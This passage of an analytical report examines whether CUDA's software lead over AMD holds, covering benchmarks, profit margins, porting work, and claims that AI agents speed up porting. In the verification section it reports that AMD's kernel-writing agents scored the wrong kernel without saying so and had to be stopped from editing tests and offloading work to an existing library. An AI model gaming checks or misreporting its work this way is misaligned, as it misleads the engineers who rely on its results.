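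Throughput also doesn't measure reliability. The failure rate of training jobs on AMD's chips has more than halved from its peak and is still falling towards that of Meta's Nvidia machines. Some faults silently corrupted results without stopping the job, so Meta built its own checks, which caught more than twice as many of these errors as AMD's diagnostic tool.

AMD and Meta both have an interest in a good result for AMD. Twelve of the paper's authors work at AMD. Meta can earn AMD shares by buying enough AMD hardware, according to Shan and colleagues. A credible alternative to Nvidia also helps Meta bargain with Nvidia. However, the software changes and the models where AMD lost are both public.

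### SemiAnalysis raises AMD's chances

Meta can assign specialists to every slow kernel. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind InferenceX, tries to measure what customers get from public software. Its opinion of AMD has changed a lot since its first tests in late 2024.

SemiAnalysis at one time saw no chance of AMD closing the gap with Nvidia. AMD's software was so faulty that for many months SemiAnalysis reported more bugs to AMD than anyone else, and dozens of AMD engineers worked through its reports. Shan and colleagues write that AMD had already lost an important customer, Microsoft, which dropped its accelerators after the MI300X and skipped the next two because of poor software and unreliable memory chips from Samsung.

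In April 2025 SemiAnalysis raised its estimate from zero to a meaningful chance, mainly because AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had begun to treat software as urgent. AMD's code still lagged in November 2025, when Hu and colleagues found that experts had written its fastest kernels in assembly, the lowest-level language for a chip, and that many common operations had no well-tuned kernel. Their own kernel for attention's forward pass had about 500 lines and was faster on average than every AMD version they tested on the same chip, which means AMD's software had left some of the chip's performance unused.

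By July 2026 Shan and colleagues no longer considered ROCm broken. They gave AMD a "great chance of success" if it solved the production problems with its new rack, Helios, and gave its programmers enough GPUs.

Part of Nvidia's software lead comes from owning more hardware, because programmers need GPUs to test their code, and so do the AI agents that now write much of it. AMD expected 2,000 more GPUs for internal use that month and 6,000 later in the year. Shan and colleagues estimate that even then it would have less than a tenth of Nvidia's internal capacity. Shortly before their article appeared, AMD's managers took machines away from the team that works on vLLM. The team lost much of its progress towards running at least 90% of the tests that every change to the Nvidia version must pass.

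SemiAnalysis's estimates are judgements about AMD's commercial prospects and are not calculated from measured speed. SemiAnalysis also helps AMD fix its software, so it is partly judging its own work.

### Results by workload

InferenceX shows where AMD has caught up. The table covers AMD's MI355X, the liquid-cooled version of the MI350X, in the summer of 2026. MiniMax M3 is a model from the Chinese lab MiniMax.

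| Workload | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, prompts of fixed length | AMD has caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3, using its own inference engine | Shan and colleagues |
| Several machines, separate prefill and decode | AMD improved quickly after MiniMax M3's release, but had been many months behind on DeepSeek R1 | Shan and colleagues |
| Long sessions of coding agents | Nvidia does very well on many leading models, AMD on some models in specific comparisons | Quilici and colleagues |

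AMD does well on a single machine, but its engine, ATOM, lacks several features that commercial services need, according to Shan and colleagues. It cannot spread a model's experts over many machines or move KV caches from HBM to ordinary memory or disk.

Moving KV caches matters most for coding agents, which repeatedly return to the same long history. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now make up most production inference, so the workloads on which AMD has most clearly caught up are becoming less important.

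Developers have already used the benchmark's agent test to guide more than 70 improvements to the public engines and libraries it measures. Some are for Nvidia's chips and others for AMD's, so a few months of work can change any of these rankings.

### Methods that fail in combination

A large inference service uses several methods at once, such as separating prefill from decode, spreading experts over many GPUs, storing weights in FP4, using speculative decoding and having each GPU compute attention for its own group of users. AMD has made each method work on its own, but combinations have crashed, run slowly or given wrong answers.

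Five methods that an operator can switch on or off give 32 combinations to test, before counting different models, batch sizes and network layouts. Many of the tests need several machines at once, and AMD's programmers lack those machines.

Some of the errors are hard to notice. In one case, AMD's FP4 mixture-of-experts kernel added up results in a block of memory without clearing it first, so leftover values could enter the sum. DeepSeek R1 still produced fluent text but scored zero on the GSM8K mathematics test. AMD fixed the error in June 2026.

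A smaller error remained in July and, like the earlier one, would not have shown up in a speed test alone. When R1 handled 64 requests at once with its experts spread over several GPUs, it solved about 80% of the problems, compared with about 94% at every other number of requests tested. AMD attributed the error to rare rounding problems in its low-precision kernels and declined to prioritise a fix.

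Other combinations fail visibly. Engineers excluded one set-up for Moonshot's Kimi model from testing after a memory fault on the GPU. Another runs only if engineers switch off an important optimisation, which records a sequence of kernels and launches them together.

AMD has made progress here too. Nightly tests now run DeepSeek-V4 on two machines, combining separate prefill and decode, attention and experts split across GPUs, and multi-token prediction. In other trials, four machines successfully ran DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi with experts split across 16 GPUs. But Shan and colleagues conclude that AMD still cannot assume that a combination of these techniques that works for one model will work for the next.

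Since early 2024, open-source software for Nvidia's chips has reportedly supported running prefill and decode separately while spreading a model's experts across many chips. AMD's first public instructions for combining the two techniques appeared about two years later, in January 2026.

Crashes and wrong answers are clearly software faults, but the difference in speed is harder to divide between software and hardware. Nvidia's racks join 72 GPUs with fast links, while AMD's MI355X has such links only to the seven other GPUs in its server. When a job needs more than eight GPUs, even perfect software would have to send much of AMD's traffic over a slower network. Comparing the MI355X with an eight-GPU B200 server instead of a GB300 rack removes this difference.

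Helios, AMD's first rack with 72 linked GPUs, should allow a fairer comparison, but AMD's programmers have to rewrite and retest many kernels for it because its MI455X chip has a different instruction set from the MI355X. Nvidia's new Rubin GPU uses instructions very similar to Blackwell's. In July, basic support for the MI455X was arriving quickly, but none of AMD's software could yet spread experts across the rack, one of the main uses of its fast links.

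### Does the gap in profit margins measure CUDA?

*Rethinking NVIDIA's Moat in the AI Stack*, from the investment newsletter FUNDA (2026), tries to infer the value of CUDA from company accounts in three steps.

1. Firms that design chips, leave the manufacturing to others and sell little software have gross margins of roughly 46–57%. AMD is at the top of this range.
2. Firms that also sell software, such as Broadcom, Cisco and Arista, earn 63–68%. Without the software revenue, FUNDA writes, their margins would fall to 50–55%.
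3. Nvidia reports no separate software revenue but earns 75%. Its customers must therefore be paying for CUDA in the price of the hardware, and the 18-point difference from AMD "is the CUDA moat".

AMD is a sensible comparison because it has the same business model as Nvidia and many of the same customers. Their chips also have similar rooflines, so peak speed can't explain Nvidia's higher margin.

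Step 2 is weaker than it looks. FUNDA puts Arista's gross margin at 63%, with software making up 17% of revenue. For the hardware to have a margin of 55%, the software's would have to be about 100%. If the software's margin were a more ordinary 80%, the hardware's would be nearly 60%, so a hardware firm can exceed FUNDA's range without an equivalent of CUDA.

The margin gap has also changed since FUNDA wrote in April 2026. NVIDIA's margin in its latest quarter was 74.8% under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). AMD's was 54%, according to 凤凰网's *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%* (2026), a Chinese news report on its results. AMD (2026) reported the same margin for the previous quarter. Both firms also publish an adjusted margin, which leaves out certain costs.

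| | Nvidia | AMD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter, GAAP | 74.8% | 54% | 21 points |
| Latest quarter, adjusted | 74.9% | 56% | 19 points |
| Forecast for the next quarter | 71–72% | about 55% | 16–17 points |

If the forecasts are right, the gap will shrink by two or three points, or about an eighth, in three months. CUDA's value is unlikely to fall by that proportion so quickly.

Nvidia's margin is 21 percentage points higher than AMD's. For each dollar of production cost, Nvidia receives $3.97 in revenue, 83% more than AMD's $2.17. Software must account for some of this difference, but at least five other factors also affect it.

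Product mix may explain part of the gap between Nvidia's and AMD's gross margins. Data centres bring in 93% of Nvidia's revenue. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that their share of AMD's revenue was 64%, up from 47% a year earlier. AMD's share includes ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. Another 28% of AMD's revenue came from chips for PCs and games, where its operating margin was 15%, compared with 34% in data centres. AMD's results don't give a gross margin for each business. Assuming a gross margin of 40% for PCs and games, the rest of AMD earned about 59%, which would cut the gap with Nvidia from 21 percentage points to about 15.

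**Networking.** Nvidia designs the switches that join the GPUs in its racks, while AMD has to buy them from Broadcom at a price that includes Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom earned its company-wide margin of 68% on a switch chip, a chip that cost $32 to make would cost AMD $100. But Nvidia's own network products probably do not raise its average margin directly. FUNDA puts the margin on the GPU chip alone at about 84%, so Nvidia's other products must earn less than its 75% average. Fast links raise the margin mainly by making each GPU more useful, which lets Nvidia charge more for it.

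AMD's MI455X has more silicon than Nvidia's Rubin and uses a newer manufacturing process for its compute dies, but its peak FP8 rate is only 14% higher. Shan and colleagues attribute this to AMD's weaker GPU design. The extra silicon raises AMD's cost per chip and lowers its margin, whatever software customers run.

Nvidia has 12 times AMD's data-centre revenue, so it can place bigger orders and reserve capacity earlier. Buyers who need thousands of working machines by a certain date will pay more to the supplier most likely to deliver them. Scarcity raises AMD's prices too, so it explains the price gap only to the extent that Nvidia is the safer supplier.

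AMD is offering Meta and OpenAI its own shares as a reward for large purchases. Shan and colleagues calculate that if the two companies buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600, the shares could be worth up to 105% of what they paid for the hardware. US accounting rules generally treat such shares as a discount, which reduces revenue. For example, hardware that costs $46 and sells for $100 has a margin of 54%, but if the buyer also receives $10 worth of shares, the margin falls to 49%. This accounting effect was a main topic when AMD presented its latest results, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). AMD is clearly at a disadvantage if it offers such terms, but its customers may want compensation for the risk of adopting a new rack as much as for weaker software.

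Gross margin also excludes the cost of writing software, because firms record programmers' pay as an operating expense. In the latest quarter, Nvidia's operating expenses were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue, while AMD's were about $4.4 billion, or 33%. Nvidia's scale lets it spend about twice as much as AMD from a much smaller share of revenue. This advantage helps pay for CUDA, but the gross margin figure that FUNDA uses does not reflect it.

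According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's software improved enormously between late 2024 and the summer of 2026. Nvidia's margin barely changed over that period, though it should have fallen if it mainly reflected the poor state of AMD's software. Either something else supports Nvidia's prices, or most buyers do not yet trust AMD's improvements enough to change their orders.

### What software can account for

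Software explains part of the speed difference between Nvidia's and AMD's chips, but the evidence doesn't show what share of Nvidia's profits is due to software. On one machine, most of AMD's early speed deficit was due to software. The chips' specifications matched those of Nvidia's, and new code made the same chips several times faster on some models. Little of that deficit remains on the models that AMD's engineers have tuned most carefully.

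On Meta's recommendation models, AMD's chips now match Nvidia's B200 in average speed, but they need more power to do so, and Meta has slowed the B200 down. Faster kernels contributed a 19% gain on one of those models, which suggests how much speed a direct port can lose even at a company with expert programmers.

When a job runs across many AMD machines, software causes the crashes and wrong answers, but software and slower links both reduce speed. Nobody can properly separate their effects on speed until AMD's 72-GPU rack runs the same tests as Nvidia's.

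Even a rough percentage for software's share of Nvidia's profit advantage would be a guess. CUDA's value could exceed the 21-point gap in gross margin, because better software helps Nvidia sell more chips as well as charge more for each, and gross margin reflects only the higher price.

The value of Nvidia's software also depends on the buyer. Meta can spread the cost of tuning over tens of thousands of GPUs, and it now chooses AMD where AMD is cheaper. A company with a few dozen GPUs and no kernel specialists gets whatever speed the public software provides and has to find out for itself which combinations fail. For that company, software may still be the main reason to buy from Nvidia.

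## What does it cost to move AI work to another chip, and have agents cut that cost?

A company that wants to replace Nvidia's chips has to port its software so that it runs correctly and fast on the new ones. According to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026), a Chinese news report, bringing up a new AI chip usually takes dozens of engineers months of work, and Anthropic puts the normal time at 6 to 12 months.

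Porting software to another chip costs about the same however many chips a company buys, but the savings grow with each chip. In an invented example, 30 engineers working for nine months at $40,000 a month each would cost $10.8 million. If each new chip saved $5,000 over its life, the company would have to buy more than 2,160 chips for the port to pay off. If AI agents cut the cost of the port to a tenth, it would have to buy more than 216.

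### The parts of a port

| Part | What changes between Nvidia and AMD | What happens if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code | Function names and low-level instructions | The program does not compile |
| Replacing libraries | Ready-made kernels, communication software | An operation is missing or uses slow generic code |
| Retuning | Thread groups, tile sizes, memory access | The program runs slowly |
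| Checking numbers | Order of additions, number formats | The model gives wrong answers without an error message |
| Running at scale | Networks, restarts, combinations of features | Jobs crash, sometimes only on many machines |

A compiler reports untranslated code at once. Wrong answers may go unnoticed until somebody compares the model's results with those from the old chip.

### How automatic translation works

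AMD designed HIP to resemble CUDA so closely that software can do much of the translation, and it offers two tools for this. The simpler one searches the code's text for CUDA names and replaces them. For example, cudaMalloc, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes hipMalloc, and calls to cuBLAS become calls to hipBLAS, which passes the work to AMD's own matrix kernels. The other tool analyses the program as a compiler would, so it handles complicated code better, but the code must first compile under CUDA.

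The kernels change little in translation because HIP's keywords for numbering threads and sharing memory are nearly the same as CUDA's. AMD's compiler then turns the translated source code into instructions for AMD's chips. PyTorch's developers build their AMD version this way, and its users still select an AMD GPU by the name "cuda".

The tools cannot translate code that has no counterpart on the other chip. Fast kernels often contain passages in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, or use matrix instructions that exist on only one generation of Nvidia GPUs. Someone has to rewrite these passages. Most of them are in matrix multiplication and attention, so a tool can convert nearly every line of a program and still fail to convert the part that determines its speed.

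As Meta found, translated code also keeps choices that suited the old chip. Suppose a matrix kernel works on a 256 × 64 tile of two-byte numbers from each of its two inputs, and holds three pairs of tiles on the chip so that it can fetch ahead while it computes. Each pair takes 64 KB, so three take 192 KB. That fits into the 256 KB of fast memory in each of a B200's processor blocks, but not into the 160 KB in each of an MI350X's. On the AMD chip, the kernel will not start until somebody reduces it to two pairs, and it then waits for memory more often because it has less data in reserve.

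AMD's own tests suggest how slow working code can be. AMD (2026) compared ROCm 7.0 with a preview of its newer software on the same eight MI355Xs. Inference became 3.3 times as fast on average across three models, and training 2.4 times, so the older software had run inference at only about 30% of the speed the chips later reached. AMD credits AI-driven optimisation, but the comparison also includes other changes. For one model, AMD switched to a different inference engine. For Kimi K2.5, the older setup used vLLM 0.16, which predates the fix for a fault that had kept the model from using AMD's fast attention kernel. That fix probably accounts for part of the average inference speedup.

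### Groups of 32 threads or 64

A GPU runs its threads in groups that carry out the same instruction together. On Nvidia's chips, a group is called a warp and has 32 threads. On AMD's data-centre GPUs up to the MI355X, it is called a wavefront and has 64.

The difference in group size can produce wrong results. Threads in a group can pass numbers to each other directly, and many kernels use this to add up a list. In a warp, each thread first adds the number held by the thread 16 places further on, then does the same at distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five steps, the first thread holds the total of all 32 numbers. A wavefront has 64 threads, so it needs an extra first step at a distance of 32. If a translated kernel still starts at 16 but saves one total per wavefront, it leaves out half the numbers, so adding 64 ones gives 32.

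In other cases the result is right but the kernel is slow. If a program divides work into portions of 32 threads, half of every wavefront does nothing. When threads in a group take different branches of an if-statement, the chip must run both branches for the whole group, and this happens more often in larger groups.

Porting CUDA kernels to AMD's new MI455X should be easier than porting them to earlier AMD chips. The MI455X uses groups of 32 threads, as Nvidia's chips do, and Shan and colleagues describe its unit for copying data from HBM as almost identical to Nvidia's. But AMD's existing fast kernels assume 64 threads, and nobody had written 32-thread versions when PyTorch's basic support for the MI455X arrived in July 2026. Several of the most useful matrix kernels were unavailable, and attention support was only a preview. A company that has just moved to the MI355X would have to repeat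 some of that work to move to the MI455X.

### Libraries that keep changing

Replacing a library takes continuing work because the original keeps changing. NIXL, an open-source library from Nvidia, moves KV caches between machines. AMD used to maintain its own copy, which took up its engineers' time whenever Nvidia changed the original. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis put AMD in touch with Nvidia's maintainers, and in June they accepted support for AMD's GPUs into NIXL itself. In a later test, NIXL moved data between two MI355X machines at 341 gigabits a second.

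Shan and colleagues report that in 2025 Nvidia declined to help AMD adapt to a planned redesign of NCCL, the communication library on which AMD based its own.

Some replacements arrive late and then need repair. SGLang's developers had planned to add a method in early 2025 that hides communication delays by alternating between two batches of requests. AMD's library for spreading experts over many GPUs gained support for the method in February 2026. Within days, a maintainer asked for that support to be removed because it had broken the automated tests. Five or six engineers do most of the work on the library.

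Reliability at scale has to be tested separately. Most companies manage inference across many machines with a program called Kubernetes. For one widely used inference system that runs on it, the nightly tests of AMD's network card covered none of the things tested on Nvidia's. AMD had planned to close this gap by July 2026 but missed the date because it lacked stable test machines.

### How to tell whether the answers are right

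Two correct kernels rarely give exactly the same result, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions differs between chips. In BF16, the representable numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 does the same. If the kernel adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. Real kernels keep their running totals in more precise formats, which makes the differences much smaller but does not eliminate them.

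A tester therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept. Correct kernels fail if the limit is too strict, but if it is too loose, a kernel that drops a few numbers passes, and small errors can add up over a model's many layers.

The next check is to run the whole model on a set of problems, but this can still miss real damage. GSM8K, the test that exposed AMD's faulty kernels, has 1,319 problems. If a model solves about 94% of them, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points from chance alone, so a port that makes the model one point worse would be hard to detect. The test would need about 4,500 problems for a one-point loss to be twice the standard deviation. Comparing the two chips' answers problem by problem requires fewer.

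### Routes that avoid rewriting

In Triton, a programmer describes what should happen to each tile, and the compiler arranges the threads and chooses instructions for the particular chip. The same source code can therefore work on chips that run threads in groups of 32 or 64. Triton code can be slow, as FlashAttention-4's lead over a Triton kernel showed, but Meta's hand-written Triton kernels were fast on AMD's chips. The best tile sizes still differ between chips, so someone has to search for them again when the code moves to a new one.

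TileLang, another language based on Python, gives the programmer more control over where data sits and when it moves. For its V3.2-Exp model in 2025, DeepSeek published kernels in both TileLang and CUDA, recommending TileLang for readability and research and CUDA for speed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since said that coding agents and TileLang make AI software easier to develop, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider article.

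Lattner's firm Modular sells the Mojo language and an inference engine with kernels written in it. The same Mojo source can run on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, with separate versions of the parts that must differ between them. Modular now belongs to Qualcomm, which designs AI chips and would benefit if customers could leave CUDA more easily.

Luminal, a startup, wants to automate the tuning. Wheatley (2026) explains in *With $23M in funding, Luminal is the latest startup* that the company's compiler generates many ways of running a neural network on the target chip, times them, and keeps the code for the fastest. This replaces engineers' time with machine time, but the compiler still needs a description of each new chip's instructions.

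Google's TPUs cannot run GPU kernels. PyTorch/XLA records the operations in a PyTorch model as a graph and passes it to XLA, Google's compiler, which generates TPU code. A standard model may need few changes. But XLA may have to recompile the model if the shapes of its inputs change, and developers must rewrite any hand-written CUDA kernels in Pallas, Google's kernel language.

The most direct route is a translation layer, which lets a finished CUDA program run on another chip without its source code. One such layer, ZLUDA, replaces Nvidia's driver library and converts the program's PTX into instructions for an AMD GPU when the program starts. AMD paid for part of this work and then withdrew its support. In 2024 it had the developer take down the code it had funded, and he restarted from an older version.

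Nvidia's licence terms discourage this route. The CUDA toolkit's licence covers developing applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. Since 2021 the online version of the licence has also forbidden users to decompile or disassemble the toolkit's output to translate it for another maker's platform. That clause is aimed at layers such as ZLUDA. It does not stop a company from converting its own source code to HIP, or from compiling it with a tool such as Spectral Compute's SCALE, which turns CUDA source into programs for AMD GPUs. The clause may not hold everywhere, because European Union law, for instance, allows decompilation under certain conditions to make programs work together, and a contract cannot remove that right.

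### Anthropic's weekend

The best-known claim about agents and porting comes from Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, speaking at AMD's conference in July 2026. In the transcript of AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Brown recalls that AMD supplied a rack of MI355 GPUs for evaluation and that Anthropic expected a long process. One engineer connected the rack to Claude, asked it to get the machine running and left it working over the weekend. The resulting graph showed "the actual performance of our leading model" rising throughout. Anthropic declined AMD's offer of engineering help, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

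Shan and colleagues describe this as Claude bringing up Anthropic's internal inference stack. Brown said only that a model ran and kept getting faster. Brown did not give its speed, compare the chip with those Anthropic already used, or indicate that the result was ready for customers. A large speedup is also easy to achieve from a slow start, as the 33-fold gain for DeepSeek-V4 Pro on the same chip showed.

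In a November presentation to investors for its planned share sale, Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview had adapted prompt processing for one internal model to the MI355X in about three days, with usable performance. It said Claude had ported or written nearly 100% of the kernels with little human help. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) reports the same timeframe and also notes that the work covered only prompt processing for one model.

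Three days would be 60 to 120 times faster than 6 to 12 months, but the two periods cover different work. 快科技 notes that the three days did not include training, all of inference or every performance optimisation. The claim covers prompt processing, or prefill, but not decode. Prefill alone could still be useful in a service that runs the two phases on separate machines, if Anthropic can pass the KV caches from AMD's chips to whatever chips handle decode. "Usable" is also a weak standard for a company that spends heavily on computing, since it needs twice as many machines if its chips run at half their attainable speed.

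The July and November accounts may describe the same work, so counting them as two successes could be a mistake. Both concern the MI355X and one model, and the durations are similar, since a long weekend lasts about three days. Neither account mentions a check by anyone outside Anthropic.

Anthropic and AMD both gain from the story. The day before Brown's talk, AMD announced that it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to install up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's new GPUs. AMD's engineers will also use Claude widely, including to speed up the development of ROCm. A weekend port suggests that customers need not fear AMD's software. It also advertises Claude's programming ability and shows Anthropic's suppliers that the company can use others. By November Anthropic also had shares to sell, having filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October.

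The order is some evidence that the port went well. James (2026) reported in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that Anthropic was already using MI355Xs when it agreed to the deal, so it knew more about AMD's software than an ordinary customer would. But AMD's investment also makes the purchase more attractive, and the first gigawatt is due only in the first half of 2027. It will consist of MI455Xs, so Claude or Anthropic's engineers will have to adapt the MI355X kernels to 32-thread groups.

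Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of infrastructure, made a similar claim at the same conference but gave no figures. He said AI was already automating a significant part of the work of programming AMD's GPUs, including in production. He also described OpenAI's engineers working alongside AMD's to prepare the new Helios racks. OpenAI holds rights to acquire up to 10% of AMD's shares, according to Fierce Network.

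### Infinity's ten hours

Jeremy Nixon, a former Google Brain researcher who founded the startup Infinity, told Business Insider that his company's agents took 10 hours to rebuild CUDA-like software for d-Matrix, a startup that designs inference chips. Nixon sees the result as proof that rivals are getting past one of Nvidia's biggest moats.

Ten hours might be enough to produce something "CUDA-like" if that means a basic set of kernels and the software that launches them. CUDA also includes developer tools and communication libraries, and it has had almost 20 years of testing on customers' programs. The articles in 凤凰网科技 and The Next Web give no speed for Infinity's software and identify no model that runs on it or outsider who has tested it. Infinity and d-Matrix both benefit if people believe the claim, Infinity by gaining customers and d-Matrix because software is a major obstacle for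 any new chip.

### Smaller claims with public code

SemiAnalysis's work is easier to check because its agents' code is public and the maintainers of open-source engines reviewed it. For each new model and chip, an agent finds the published instructions, connects them to the InferenceX benchmark and starts the tests. If the engine fails, the agent looks for the cause and proposes a fix, with some guidance from the team. Among other results, this work let MiniMax M3 use speculative decoding on AMD's GPUs and an FP8 KV cache on the older MI300X.

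Shan and colleagues write that a team of 2.5 engineers could not have worked this fast three to six months earlier. They conclude that the work of writing and testing software protects Nvidia less than it did a year ago. But their agents were repairing engines that mostly worked, which is a much smaller job than porting a whole system to an unfamiliar chip.

AMD has automated part of the tuning with Hyperloom, an open-source system that finds the slowest kernels in an inference service and has agents rewrite them. It accepts a new kernel only if the whole service gets faster. On the MI355X, one rewrite made a service 21.8% faster, while mixture-of-experts kernels improved by only about 10%. AMD says Hyperloom does in hours what used to take specialists weeks. That may be true of the tuning. Gains of this size suggest that Hyperloom helps in the later stages of a port, but they don't measure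 how long a complete port takes.

### Is verification the bottleneck?

Bing Xu, who founded the AI software startup INT21, accepts that agents write code quickly but argues that "verification is the biggest bottleneck". CUDA has the most developed tools for finding errors and measuring performance, so Xu expects agents to work better with it than with rival software. If so, more use of agents would give developers another reason to stay with Nvidia. Nvidia bought Xu's previous company, and Xu worked at Nvidia until April 2026, so he knows the company first-hand but may also be loyal to it.

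AMD's experience supports the first half of the argument. Its kernel-writing agent, GEAK, had a bug that made it score the old kernel instead of the new one without reporting the mistake. AMD also had to stop agents from editing the tests and from passing the work to an existing library. Anush Elangovan, who heads AMD's AI software, runs 10 to 12 coding agents in parallel and says testing is the new code review, according to the podcast Chain of Thought.

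Testing also takes hardware. Ten agents that each test a model with its experts spread over 64 GPUs need 640 GPUs, unless they wait for one another or use a simulator. If agents make code cheap to write, a chip firm with few spare machines can end up with a long queue for tests.

Xu's conclusion about CUDA is less certain. Most checks in a port compare a kernel's output with a known answer and measure its speed, and other firms can build tools for that. Nvidia's more lasting advantage may be in dealing with rare failures, which show up only after many customers have run the software on many machines.

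Lattner calls the excitement "very overblown", though he agrees that agents make chip software somewhat easier to build. He thinks writing code is a small part of the job and preparing it for production is the hard part. As in Amdahl's law, the remaining work limits how much time agents can save. If writing code takes 30 weeks of a 100-week port and agents do it 20 times as fast, the port still takes 71.5 weeks. Agents also have few public examples of chip software to learn from, compared with ordinary applications.

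The 30% figure is invented. Agents also now do more than write code. Hyperloom profiles and tunes it, and SemiAnalysis's agents diagnose errors in complete engines. If agents also do most of the tuning and testing, porting will take much less time. The shortage of examples may also matter less now that AMD publishes most of its kernels and has packaged its engineers' advice for coding agents. Lattner, like everyone else in this dispute, has a product to sell. His company has a portable software stack, so it gains if customers doubt that agents can build one for them.

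Some of the cost of moving to another chip could remain even after agents have written the kernels. Amazon's internal documents, for example, reportedly called CUDA a roadblock for its in-house chips, Trainium and Inferentia. Amazon can write kernels for those chips, but its cloud customers have programs and working routines built around CUDA. Agents can help convert the programs, but customers' staff still have to learn new tools and check that the converted programs are reliable.

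Nvidia also uses agents. Ankit Patel, its vice-president for developer ecosystems, told Business Insider that they speed up the development of CUDA and let Nvidia test it on a larger scale. So even if agents let a rival port today's kernels in much less time, Nvidia may have released faster ones by then.

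## If AI makes software cheap, does a software advantage disappear?

Although Nvidia can use coding agents too, some investors and AI researchers expect it to lose from cheap software. Their argument has three steps:

1. Nvidia's lead over other chip designers consists largely of software.
2. AI will write such software cheaply.
3. Rivals will therefore catch up, and Nvidia will lose its high margins.

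*Will OpenAI's o3 reduce NVidia's moat?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, made an early version of this argument. It predicted that AI would first automate jobs with objectively correct answers, and described Nvidia's moat as "software which does math". It argued that AMD or Google could write a large set of tests for PyTorch and have AI work on their software until it passed. One reply pointed out that SCALE, a tool that compiles CUDA code for AMD's GPUs, already reproduced what CUDA does. If Nvidia was still ahead, the remaining obstacle for its rivals had to be speed, hardware or both, and tests for correct answers don't detect slow kernels.

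In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel raised a broader version of this question. He reasoned that Nvidia's own product is close to software because other companies do the manufacturing, and asked, "if software gets commoditized, does Nvidia get commoditized?" Huang doubted it, because the engineering that turns electricity into valuable tokens is "far from deeply understood". A LessWrong commenter on *p.b.'s Shortform* (p.b., 2024) was closer to Patel's view and suggested that advanced AI could make chip design easy to replicate for anyone with equal computing power. Software will probably get cheap sooner than chip design, since an agent can test a kernel in seconds but a chip has to be manufactured first.

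Step 1 is partly true, as the comparison with AMD showed. GPT-6 Astra's kernels and the three-day port that Downing reported are good evidence for step 2, although testing remains slow. But step 3 does not follow, because cheap software also helps Nvidia, and rivals catch up only if it helps them more.

### Besiroglu's reply

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, disputes step 3 in *Tamay's Shortform*. He accepts that matching existing software will get cheaper, but argues that the reward for improving software grows with the market. A new kernel that cuts running costs by 1% saves $1 billion on $100 billion of computing, but $80 million on $8 billion. The firm with more chips in use can therefore justify spending more on the same improvement, so it keeps moving ahead.

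Besiroglu estimates that modern tools let programmers match the web browsers and operating systems of the 2000s in less than a thousandth of the hours they originally took. Yet Google now spends far more on Chrome, and Microsoft on Windows, than technology firms spent on such software then. He expects spending on GPU software to grow in the same way, as firms pay for more AI computing, better agents and better ways of testing.

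The browser example also shows how a frontier product can stop giving its owner a competitive advantage. The best browser engine is expensive to develop, but competitors can use it for free because Google publishes most of Chrome's code as the open-source project Chromium. Microsoft rebuilt its own browser, Edge, on Chromium in 2020.

Besiroglu also denies that access to the same AI model gives everyone the same results. He writes that a customer who rents Google's Gemini cannot match AlphaProof, the specialised system that Google DeepMind used on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. That example is now weak, because a general version of Gemini beat AlphaProof's score a year later. The FastKernels test is better evidence, since two agents built on the same Claude model got very different results. But the better agent relied on extra planning and review steps, which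 a rival can also adopt.

Huang says Nvidia's engineers often speed up an AI lab's software by 50%, or by a factor of two or three. These labs have the best models and strong programmers of their own. If Huang is right, knowing the chip well still makes a big difference, but he doesn't name a lab or give a baseline.

Besiroglu is not optimistic about Nvidia in the long term. Its largest customers are all trying to build substitutes for its GPUs, and replacing it would be worth a trillion dollars. Rapid technical progress also tends to produce substitutes. He sees Nvidia's trouble with CoWoS-L, a TSMC method of packaging several chips together, as a sign that Nvidia is less able to stay ahead. None of these reasons depends on AI making software cheap, so someone can accept his reply and still expect Nvidia to decline.

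### Why a bigger market can have fewer competitors

Economists have studied a similar mechanism since John Sutton's 1991 book on sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves a market. If entry requires only a factory with a fixed cost, a bigger market has room for more firms. But if firms can win customers by spending more on research or advertising, a bigger market leads them to spend more, and entry gets harder. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found support for most of Sutton's predictions. Markets where firms could escalate their spending had a higher minimum concentration, and this minimum fell more slowly as markets grew. In relatively large markets of this kind, escalation blocked entry altogether.

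Bakker applies the theory to silent films in *The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry*. In the 1900s, European producers at times supplied half of the American market. Spending on films then escalated while the US market grew rapidly, and by 1920 European films had virtually disappeared from America. Eight companies came to dominate the international business.

In the film industry, escalation helped the producers with the best access to the growing market, and the established European exporters lost out. Nvidia currently has both the lead and the larger market. If a rival's chips came to do more of the world's AI work, the same mechanism would favour that rival.

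### A model with two firms

Whether a bigger market preserves Nvidia's lead depends on how quickly extra software effort stops paying off. The following model is an invented illustration, not Besiroglu's own. A firm buys an amount of software effort, s, at a price of 1 per unit. AI makes each unit θ times as productive, so the effective effort is θs. The firm earns M for each unit of performance, where M stands for the size of its market. It chooses s to maximise

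profit = M × performance − s

In the power-law case, performance is (θs)^b, with b between 0 and 1. Each further unit of effort adds less than the previous one, but performance has no upper limit. The firm stops spending when the last unit of effort earns exactly what it costs:

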